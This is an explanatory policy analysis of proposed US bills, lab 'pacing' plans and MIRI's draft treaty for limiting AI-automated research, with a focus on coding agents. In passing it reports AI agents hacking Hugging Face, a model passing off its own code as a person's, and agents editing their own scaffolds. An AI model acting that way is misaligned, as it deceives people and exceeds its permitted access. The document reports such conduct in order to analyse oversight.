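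That word could make a large difference. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day as the summary, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that reasons as well as humans. A ban on AI that matches human ability might therefore have applied to a commercial model on its first day on sale.

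The summary also includes the phrase "can easily be modified", which would matter to companies that restrict their products. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, and Anthropic can turn one into the other by changing the safeguards. If a court considered that an easy modification, the safeguards would not affect whether Fable 5 was legal.

The bill's second, broader definition affects coding agents more directly. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, the first of which is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research. Roll Call names others, such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or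 biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits. Deployment includes internal use, so the ban would also cover models that a lab uses but never releases.

### Whether the bill covers AI already on sale

Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw systems that frontier labs already have. He cites a September press release in which the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another of the listed traits. He accepts that people could debate whether the doubling that METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But "greatly" does not qualify "automate", so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the acceleration was great. He also objects that the criminal penalties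 would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The strength of this argument depends on how much of the process a system has to automate. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that in August 2026 Anthropic reported AI completing 26% of its internal AI research work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic's models have the trait if automating part of the process is enough, but no system has it yet if it must be able to automate the whole process, since agents still fail at open-ended research. A court would start from the bill's text and might give a press release little weight.

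The words "greatly accelerate" would be hard to apply even on the second reading. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, while the company's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelvefold. Either figure could describe an accelerated "process", and a twelvefold speedup is great by any ordinary standard, so Schlangen is probably right that the bill covers the best current models. But a coding agent accelerates frontier research only where it has a lab's code and chips to work with, so a defendant could argue that the capacity belongs to the lab and not to the product.

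Deleting the research trait from the bill would not exempt commercial agents, because one trait is enough. Agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face in July. Mythos 5 tried to pass off its own code as a person's, which a prosecutor could call deceiving humans. A coding agent that can edit files can often edit its own scaffold, which is arguably modifying its own functions. The bill would therefore cover frontier commercial agents for several reasons, only one of which concerns AI research, so it is poor evidence that a ban on automated research must also ban commercial agents.

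The sponsors have given a partial answer. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A model that only reads scans would presumably have none of the banned traits. But Casar was talking about the pause, which is a separate provision from the ban on traits. A release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests that the sponsors intend to cover some existing models. In it, Casar describes current AI models as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and calls on Congress to ban systems too powerful to control.

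According to the same release, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect companies to alter some systems instead of withdrawing them. A developer can train a model to refuse to attack computers, though such refusals sometimes fail. But removing a model's ability to speed up AI research would mean removing much of the skill at debugging, testing and optimising code that software customers pay for.

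Some supporters would accept that loss. Fortune reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed the bill because superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". To someone who thinks humanity's survival is at stake, losing this year's best coding agents is a weak objection, even if Schlangen has read the bill correctly.

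Other people who worry about AI think the bill is too blunt. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was open to a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, and repeated his earlier call for a federal AI agency. He opposed the bill because the ban was permanent and the United States would adopt it alone.

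### Why a ban defined by its outcome is hard to obey

A developer that starts a training run can't know what the finished model will be able to do. If the law forbids models that greatly accelerate research, the run's legality might depend on facts that nobody will learn for months.

Mythos 5 illustrates the delay. Anthropic judged in June that the model was below its own threshold for automated research. METR's staff did not arrive until August and published their assessment in November, and the answer still depended on how they analysed the data. A lawyer advising Anthropic would have had no basis for an opinion before the training run and would have had to choose between analyses in November.

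Criminal liability for recklessness makes this worse because it would give companies a reason to avoid testing their models, unless the law also required the tests. In American law, a reckless person usually knows about a substantial risk and goes ahead anyway. A lab that tests its model carefully and finds signs of a forbidden trait knows more about the risk than a lab that never tested.

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, Hernandez (2025) argues from a lawyer's point of view that a ban on any AI that could lead to human extinction can't work, because a regulator could only be sure that a system met the definition after the harm had happened. She wants the law to forbid specific precursors and hold developers strictly liable for them, regardless of intent. Nuclear agreements similarly use quantities that an inspector can measure, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

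The Sanders and Casar bill goes some way toward what she asks for. It names precursors, applies before any disaster, and provides for prison sentences, which addresses her fear that companies would treat fines as a business expense. But it has no numerical threshold like the 8 kilograms to define "greatly", no baseline for measuring the acceleration, and no prescribed test. The opening phrase "could lead to" also brings back the vagueness that the list was supposed to remove, since almost any improvement in AI could eventually lead to superintelligence.

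In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, TsviBT (2024) wondered how much of a problem vague definitions are, given that courts apply them all the time. Hernandez replies that society can survive a wrong verdict on whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AI. She is concerned with missing a dangerous system, but for a software company, wrongly banning a safe one matters more. Courts usually remedy that by working out a definition's meaning over many cases. This takes years, while a coding model may be on sale for only a few months before its successor arrives.

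Precise definitions have failed too. Commenters on Hernandez's post discussed the former US ban on assault weapons, which identified guns by model or by listed features. It also covered magazines that held more than ten rounds or that someone could "readily" convert to hold more, wording similar to "can easily be modified". The ten-round limit worked as a definition because anyone can count rounds. One commenter argued that the ban did little about gun deaths because many of the listed features had little to do with how dangerous a rifle was. Another thought an AI ban should start out too broad and narrow as people learn where the danger lies. That is the best argument for the breadth of the Sanders and Casar bill, although 20-year sentences are a harsh way to enforce a provisional definition.

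Hernandez expects policymakers to fall back on limits to training compute if specialists don't supply good thresholds. Those limits are crude, but a company can calculate how much compute a training run will use before starting it.

### Khanna's bill: a ban on an activity

The Human Control Over AI Act, from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would forbid recursive self-improvement. It would also forbid models from altering their core goals, containment or off switches without human involvement. Both bans would last until the government had set safeguards and a new agency had approved the activity. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from a summary that Khanna gave to the news channel CNBC, so the exact definitions are not public.

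Approval deals with much of the uncertainty about outcomes, because an official would decide on a company's application before the company spent the money. The agency would license both the training and the deployment of models, concentrating on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors inside each frontier lab would report to the agency and could see what AI agents were doing to the next model.

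Khanna's bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement. People often conflate it with "AI R&D automation", the term that the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* uses for the growing delegation of research work to AI. According to the primer, "recursive self-improvement" often refers to full automation, with no human intervention needed. If the bill used that definition, it would not ban anything the labs are known to be doing, because people at Anthropic and OpenAI still set priorities and judge results.

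A looser definition of self-improvement would cover a great deal, including Google's use of AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training, where engineers chose the problem and how to score solutions. Weco AI's agent, which rewrote another agent, comes closer to a closed loop, but Weco is not one of the four companies on Khanna's list. A definition that covered Weco but not Anthropic would be a poor fit for a bill about extinction.

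Khanna drew on conversations with the AI safety nonprofits METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research. The criminal penalties in his summary apply to acts that an employee can recognise at the time, such as disabling a kill switch or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. A programmer could comply without predicting what a model will be able to do.

### Measuring the change or limiting its speed

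The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would monitor self-improving AI but would not prohibit anything. Its sponsors, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, presented it as a response to a July letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. According to a release from Whitesides's office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would track how well AI systems develop later models on their own and test frontier models for that ability before release. CAISI could also request developers' internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review and the methods behind those estimates.

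A law that only requires measurement does not need to draw a sharp line between what is allowed and what is banned. CAISI could record that the share of lightly supervised work at Anthropic rose from 1% to 26% without deciding whether 26% was too much. Access to the methods would also be valuable, since METR judged that Anthropic's public account understated its acceleration.

The bill has weaknesses even as a monitoring law. The government could request figures, but not demand them, under its testing agreements with the labs, so a company without an agreement might escape the requests. Standard tests also go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's did with Mythos 5. Still, a later ban could use the test results to define a word like "greatly" numerically, and the bill's House sponsors come from both parties.

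The SAFE AI Act is a broader discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*, the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A limit on the speed of AI progress avoids the argument over what counts as AI research, because it applies to the result regardless of who or what did the work. But it requires a reliable way to measure that speed. If the limit were twice the rate of some earlier period, METR's confidence interval for Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, would be consistent with either obeying the limit or exceeding it by 40%. A developer would also have trouble planning around the limit, since it can't tell exactly how much better a model will be until it has trained it. It could still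 delay a release or a further training run after the model was scored.

### One coding agent under each definition

An online shop can buy Codex, running OpenAI's best public model, and leave it running overnight to improve a small model trained on the shop's own data. OpenAI's researchers use the same agent to work on the next version of GPT.

| Proposal | OpenAI sells the agent | The shop trains a small model with it | OpenAI builds its next model with it |
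|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Illegal if the agent has any listed trait | Illegal for the same reason, if the shop "deploys" or "possesses" it | Illegal for the same reason |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Legal with a licence | Probably legal | Needs approval if it counts as recursive self-improvement |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Legal; CAISI may test the model first | Legal, and CAISI would not measure it | Legal; CAISI may request figures |
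| SAFE AI Act | Legal unless the government blocks the model as dangerous | Legal | Legal within any limit on the growth of capabilities |

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, Codex's legal status would depend on whether it has the capacity to accelerate AI research, regardless of what the shop uses it for. The best evidence of that capacity would come from OpenAI's labs, so the shop could lose its agent because of what researchers there achieved with the same model. The bill might not cover the shop itself, since a customer who rents a model over the internet doesn't obviously possess or deploy it, but the shop would still lose access if OpenAI had to stop selling the model.

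Khanna's approach can treat a software company and an AI lab differently because it depends on what each one does, but it requires monitoring the lab. His embedded auditors would have to follow thousands of agent sessions and decide when supervised help had become self-improvement. A lab could also keep a person nominally in charge to stay within the law.

### Casar's narrower ban

Casar has since called for a bill on recursive self-improvement (RSI) alone. He posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, which he thought might win some Republican votes. It would stop RSI from going ahead "unabated" until people have better control of the situation. Reason reports that when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill he already had with Sanders.

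That bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, so it is not much help. If the skinny bill used the first precursor trait, it would be subject to the same dispute over "automate" and "greatly accelerate" and would probably still cover the best coding agents on sale. If it used the strict definition that AISI describes, it would not affect customers or, for now, the labs. A drafter who wanted something in between could require a named person to approve each large training run. Staff could tell in advance whether they were about to break that rule, but it would slow research much less than "Ban RSI" suggests.

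## Pacing the Frontier: limiting automated research inside the labs

A law could also leave coding agents on sale and limit what their makers do with them. The online shop would keep Codex and could still run it overnight on its own small model. OpenAI could sell Codex to anyone but would face limits on using it to build the next version of GPT. Officials could concentrate on the few companies with the training code and chips that make an agent so useful for frontier research, without having to decide whether Codex itself is dangerous.

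This idea spread in the summer of 2026 under the name "pacing", which means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI advances. Its supporters disagree about what to limit, and some versions might not slow research at all.

### What the lab employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers write that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

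The letter had 1,224 signatures the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). An early count found 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8% of its staff on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google DeepMind (1.9%). They were a self-selected minority, but they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Some of the people asking for a way to limit automated research therefore build and sell the agents that do it.

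The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, nor did they define "pace" or "automated AI development", set a threshold, or say what should happen to commercial products. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, signed as an OpenAI employee. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes him as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Another OpenAI signer, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Ball's slowdown might never affect software customers, but the indefinite ban Carroll mentioned would stop new coding models too.

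Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the signers' admission that society may need to buy time, but accused them of "softpedaling". He doubted that the security measures and oversight they mention would help much once self-improvement began in earnest. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks its authors were right to be deliberately vague, because fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. That is a good reason for an open letter to be vague, but a law would have to choose between Ball's version and Carroll's.

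### The Institute for Progress plan

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that wants labs to shift resources toward customers, has tried to turn the letter into a policy. Two of its staff, Fist and Khan, call the term "pacing" vague and propose a conditional version:

1. CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, consults AI companies and outside evaluators and identifies the automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks.
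2. It sets a threshold for each risk in advance.
3. Labs carry on as they are while they stay below the thresholds.
4. If a lab crosses one, the government considers how to get it to move compute and staff out of the risky activity.
5. The lab puts those resources into serving customers and building new applications, or into making AI safer and society harder to harm.

IFP's examples of thresholds, which it stresses are only illustrations, include a set rate of improvement from one model to the next, an AI system finding an efficient attack on a widely used form of encryption, and an incident or series of incidents in which misaligned models cause a set amount of harm. Only the first measures the speed of research. A lab could cross the other two even if people directed every experiment, so those thresholds would restrict automated research based on what a model can do or has done, regardless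 of how much of the work agents did.

Software customers would probably benefit from the fifth step. IFP says leading AI companies now use more compute to develop their next models than to serve customers, so shifting even part of that compute to customers could make agents cheaper or loosen usage limits. IFP also argues that pacing need not slow innovation overall, because the same chips and engineers could speed up work in other fields. However, customers would wait longer for the next generation of agents.

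The plan is weakest at the fourth step. IFP wants to "incentivize" the move but does not say what the incentive would be, and it leaves open whether the government should influence where the resources go. A lab that crossed a threshold before its rivals would have strong reasons to keep going, unless the incentive was very large or its rivals had to stop too. IFP does not think the present level of automation justifies pacing.

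Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes that problem in its title. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, would address it with an industry agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would exempt the labs from parts of antitrust law so that they could legally coordinate delays. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the work has become so dangerous that it would be rational for a lab to stop alone, and that doing so would make it easier for others to stop.

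### How much compute would move

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively supplies the numbers that IFP leaves out. In one option, a frontier lab would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

A lab could try to pass off ordinary research as safety research, and inspectors would struggle to tell the difference. The AI Futures Project would therefore make labs publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share, with limited exceptions. A lab that used the share to find a better training method would then have to reveal the method to its competitors. However, labs might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to frontier models. The requirement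 might start at 5% while regulators learned how well it worked.

A rough calculation shows how much the rule could slow research. Suppose a lab now spends 60% of its compute on research. The rule cuts that to 5%, and the AI Futures Project assumes that discoveries from safety work are worth another 5%. The effective share falls to 10%, a sixfold cut. In Cotra's simple model, algorithmic progress depends on the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute, so if only the compute falls, progress slows by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. But agents also need compute to run, so if they did nearly all the labour and had to share the same 10%, labour would shrink too and the slowdown would approach sixfold.

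The effect would wear off, because the limit is a share of a growing total. If a lab's compute triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, the research allocation returns to its old size after

ln 6 / ln 3 ≈ 1.6 years.

Customers would pay for much of that growth, because the rule pushes labs to sell more. Regulators could tighten the shares over time, and the AI Futures Project wants them to do so based on measured capabilities. It also warns that most of the extra time gained from a fixed share would come while models are still relatively weak, when it expects a slowdown to matter least.

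Another of its options restricts the agents instead of the chips. For AI research, labs could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In early December 2026, this would limit Anthropic's researchers to models about as old as Claude Opus 4.6, while a bank could use Fable 5.2. Customers would get each new model before the lab could use it to build the next one. Fist and Khan say labs now appear to use their best models for weeks to months before releasing them.

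The delay would matter more if AI were improving quickly, because a nine-month-old model would be further behind the newest one. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly could accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect. The rule would need to specify whether a small update makes an old model new. Old models are still useful. When OpenAI restricted Astra for a week in August, other models took over most of the chips it had been using in one kind of training work.

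### Howard's rule for the leading lab

Jeremy Howard would restrict only the lab with the top-ranked model. Under his proposal, which Willison quotes in full, that lab must agree not to use its best model for work on frontier AI, "but everyone else should have access to it". Howard argues that the frontier then cannot advance, "by definition", and that no company gains a dangerous amount of power. He proposed this in June in response to Anthropic, which had done nearly the reverse with Fable 5.

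Howard does not want a slowdown himself. He says people should open up recursive self-improvement and "democratize it as much as possible". But he argues that a lab that does want to slow down should start with its own staff.

The frontier could still advance under Howard's rule. If Anthropic had the best model, OpenAI could use it to build a better one. OpenAI would then be the leader and would have to stop using its own model, but Anthropic could rent it and overtake OpenAI. Parker Whitfill describes the same possibility in a post on the EA Forum. OpenAI might use each GPT to train the next, up to GPT-8, and a competitor could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 without having paid for the earlier steps. The rule would therefore do more to spread power than to slow progress. It would also depend on a ranking that can be very close. On RSI Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by just over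 two percentage points.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* extends the idea to every lab. Once a lab started using a model internally, it would have to offer the same model to researchers at rival labs. An agent that was good at AI research would then no longer give its maker an advantage over its rivals, so labs would have less reason to build one and might even let someone else pay for it. An inspector would mainly have to check that rivals received the real model at a reasonable price.

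The proposal's author admits that it would probably speed up AI progress at first, because lagging labs could catch up. Labs would also still have a strong motive to build advanced coding models, which earn a lot of money from ordinary customers.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wants limits now, without waiting for a threshold or a ranking. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) calls on countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe. He credits the demand to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. Brakel also wants independent, binding oversight and more money for technology to verify a future deal between the United States and China. His short statement is more urgent than the employees' letter, but it leaves the same choices open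 because it does not define recursive self-improvement or say how far companies should limit it.

### Ways around the line

Labs use much of the same code to improve their products and their models, and for a company that sells access to a model, the next model is also the next version of the product. A rule that banned agents from a lab's research but allowed them in its product work would therefore have to sort tasks, much as Anthropic's classifier does.

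Separating AI research from other coding would be easier inside a lab than among its customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together have about 26,000 staff on LinkedIn, many of whom do not train models. An inspector at a lab could read the whole project, ask an engineer what the code was for and return a month later to see where it ended up. A classifier screening customers' requests is usually limited to the text of a request and the files the agent has opened.

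Compute shares avoid most of this sorting because everything that does not serve an outside customer counts as internal, but the regulator then has to define a customer. A lab could set up a subsidiary, sell it access to an agent and have the subsidiary do the research. Lawmakers could prevent that by treating companies under common ownership as one. Independent customers are harder to deal with. The AI Futures Project worries that a lab could have an outside company use the lab's own model to generate training data and send that data back. It would forbid labs from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers' use. That would close one route, but it would also stop a lab from using its customers' sessions to fix the agent's mistakes.

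A lab could also get finished ideas from other companies. Weco AI and Prime Intellect already run automated research outside the biggest labs, and a frontier lab could hire such a company, acquire it or read its papers. These companies don't have a frontier lab's training code and have far fewer chips, so their research would probably go more slowly. The rule would still have some effect, but less than one would expect from the figures for the lab alone.

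Frontier labs also use each other's coding agents. According to *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in August 2025 because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. If each lab faced limits only on its own agents, OpenAI could rent Claude Code and Anthropic could rent Codex. Both sales might count toward the 70% for outside customers. A workable rule would have to cover a frontier lab's use of any advanced agent, whoever made it.

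Sales of coding agents would still fund research under all of these rules. That is acceptable to IFP, which wants AI companies to stay commercially viable, but less so to someone who wants AI research to stop, because a lab could save its profits and spend them when the limits ended. Limits on internal research could also suit the company with the best-selling agent, which would keep its lead and have more compute to sell. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

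### What an inspector could examine

IFP lists dozens of figures labs could disclose, some of which would help enforce a limit on internal research. The list overlaps with the figures CAISI could request under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act.

| Record | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by use | How much goes to customers, training and experiments | A customer that is really doing the lab's research |
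| Agent logs | Who set a task, which files changed and how often people stepped in | The purpose of code that serves both products and research |
| Spending on agents per researcher | A sudden rise in reliance on agents, such as OpenAI's in 2026 | What the agents did, or a change in the price used to calculate the spending |
| Experiments designed by AI and by people | Who is choosing the questions | Staff who put their own names on an agent's ideas |
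| Dates when staff and customers got each model | Whether a lab is keeping its best agents for itself | How staff use a model after its release |

Compute is the best place to start because a lab needs records of it to run its data centres, and faking them would involve many people. IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce limits within the United States. The AI Futures Project says harsh penalties, whistleblower protections and staff interviews might be enough to verify the shares, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access.

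An agreement with China would need stronger checks, because neither side would trust the other's records. IFP describes meters that record a data centre's power use. Training tends to produce large, coordinated peaks, while running a finished model for users draws power more evenly. A lab might be able to disguise one as the other, though probably with some loss of efficiency. Even accurate meter readings would be hard to interpret for coding agents, because an agent doing AI research is also a finished model at work, and its power use might look much like that of an agent fixing a bank's software.

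Inspectors could instead rerun a small sample of the work to see whether it matched what the lab had declared, or have a trusted AI system read the logs and report only whether the lab had broken the agreement. None of these methods is mature, and by one optimistic count, barely 50 people work on them. IFP fears that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for a pause, because it is much easier for inspectors to confirm that a data centre has shut down than to confirm what it is running.

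US law so far requires few disclosures that would help inspectors. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models in internal use, but neither requires disclosures specific to automated research. IFP points out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that have shown, "when unprompted", that they can materially speed up AI research. The "unprompted" condition could exclude most automated research in labs today, because a researcher usually tells the agent what to work on.

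### Outside assessors inside the labs

Some outside evaluators already work inside the labs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He called this the key step in verifying any commitment to pacing and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive that access. The six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

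In November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Outside review has already shown that a lab's evidence can be weak. Anthropic argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had reached the top of most of the autonomy tests. Assessors who sit among the researchers can also compare staff's survey answers with the logs.

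The assessors still lack some of what they would need to enforce a limit on research. Anthropic says it will not publish commercially valuable information, such as details of its compute and training. Assessors may be able to see these figures, but a regulator or rival lab relying on published reports could not check them. During METR's earlier project at Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. The AI Futures Project's 25% rule would require an auditor to measure something close to that division.

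Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are also no agreed standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. This investment could solve the staff shortage, but an assessor that depends on a lab's money may hesitate to criticise that lab.

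Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR's October finding that Anthropic had publicly understated its acceleration suggests that the ties have not kept METR silent. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices. METR could report that Anthropic was putting too much compute into automated research, but it could not make the company stop.

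## The MIRI draft treaty: limiting training and research for everyone

A limit on research inside AI labs works only if someone can tell research from product work. An international treaty could avoid the need for that distinction by capping the size of everyone's training runs. A bank, a hospital and a frontier lab would face the same cap, and an inspector would count the arithmetic operations used in training without needing to know what the model was for.

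In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a cap on the size of training runs in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress toward artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. The halt might last for decades. Because better methods can make up for a smaller training run, MIRI would restrict research too. Officials would still have to distinguish restricted research from other research.

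### How large a training run could be

Article IV limits training compute, measured in FLOP. The table converts the limits into time on H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Size of the run | New model | Further training of an existing model | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free | Up to a week | Under 2 minutes |
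| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval | Needs approval | Up to 10 weeks | Up to 17 minutes |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval | Prohibited | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Prohibited | Over 2 years | Over 3 hours |

The times for 16 chips follow MIRI's calculation. Those for 100,000 assume that a large data centre works just as efficiently, which is optimistic.

The cap was low even by the standards of 2025. By MIRI's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the cap allows, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Reliable estimates exist for only some models. A three-month training run on 100,000 H100s would use about 770 times the permitted amount. MIRI chose a low cap partly to leave a margin in case training methods improve.

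In the middle band, a developer would submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques from an approved list. The coalition's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. *Article IV*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more lenient. It would let a run go ahead if the international agency didn't respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend that deadline.

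The technical body could also allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe. MIRI's examples are safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exceptions do sort models by use. Coding models are not among the examples, and adding them would be hard because the skills customers pay for also speed up AI research.

### Why MIRI would restrict research too

Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold each year, according to an estimate that MIRI cites. If that continued, a run of 10²² FLOP would be worth 3ᵗ × 10²² of today's FLOP after *t* years. It would match today's 10²⁴ when 3ᵗ = 100, so

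*t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

In about four years, then, anyone with $500,000 worth of chips could train in a week, without supervision, a model that would now require the largest run the treaty would allow. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research:

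1. Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed.
2. Ways to spread training over scattered sites that inspectors don't monitor, or to get around the compute limits.
3. Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The draft treaty's limits would apply whether a person or an agent does the work, so nobody would have to measure an agent's autonomy. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

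A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would class restricted research as either banned or controlled. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. The division could also change the categories. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could change a category's boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

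The words "significantly" and "dramatically" are as open to argument as "greatly accelerate" in the Sanders and Casar bill. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut to Gemini's training time is hardly dramatic, but fifty such savings from one agent could be. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* has no such qualifiers and restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. That would cover a programmer who only wanted to make a finished model cheaper to run.

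In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the drafters say they don't yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII. They also describe their numerical limits as guesses and say they are not well versed in international law. A follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), examines how governments could check compliance but deliberately leaves open which research to restrict. One reader of the draft suggested banning any system that works well when copied into a different field, which would include general coding agents.

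### What would happen to coding agents

Companies could keep selling the agents they already have. MIRI accepts that there are legitimate reasons to keep running existing services, such as current versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic could keep running Claude Code on Fable 5.2 if the chips were in monitored facilities. Any customer with more than 16 H100s' worth of connected chips would also have to keep them in a monitored facility, but could still own them and use them remotely.

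Companies could still make small updates to existing models. They could teach a model a new programming language with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training, though runs above 10²² FLOP would have to use approved techniques. The cap applies to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up a series of monthly updates, so a company might get around the cap that way. Changes to prompts don't count as training, which leaves some room to improve agents without changing their weights. But a new model would have to be smaller than those of 2025, so the commercial frontier would effectively stop advancing.

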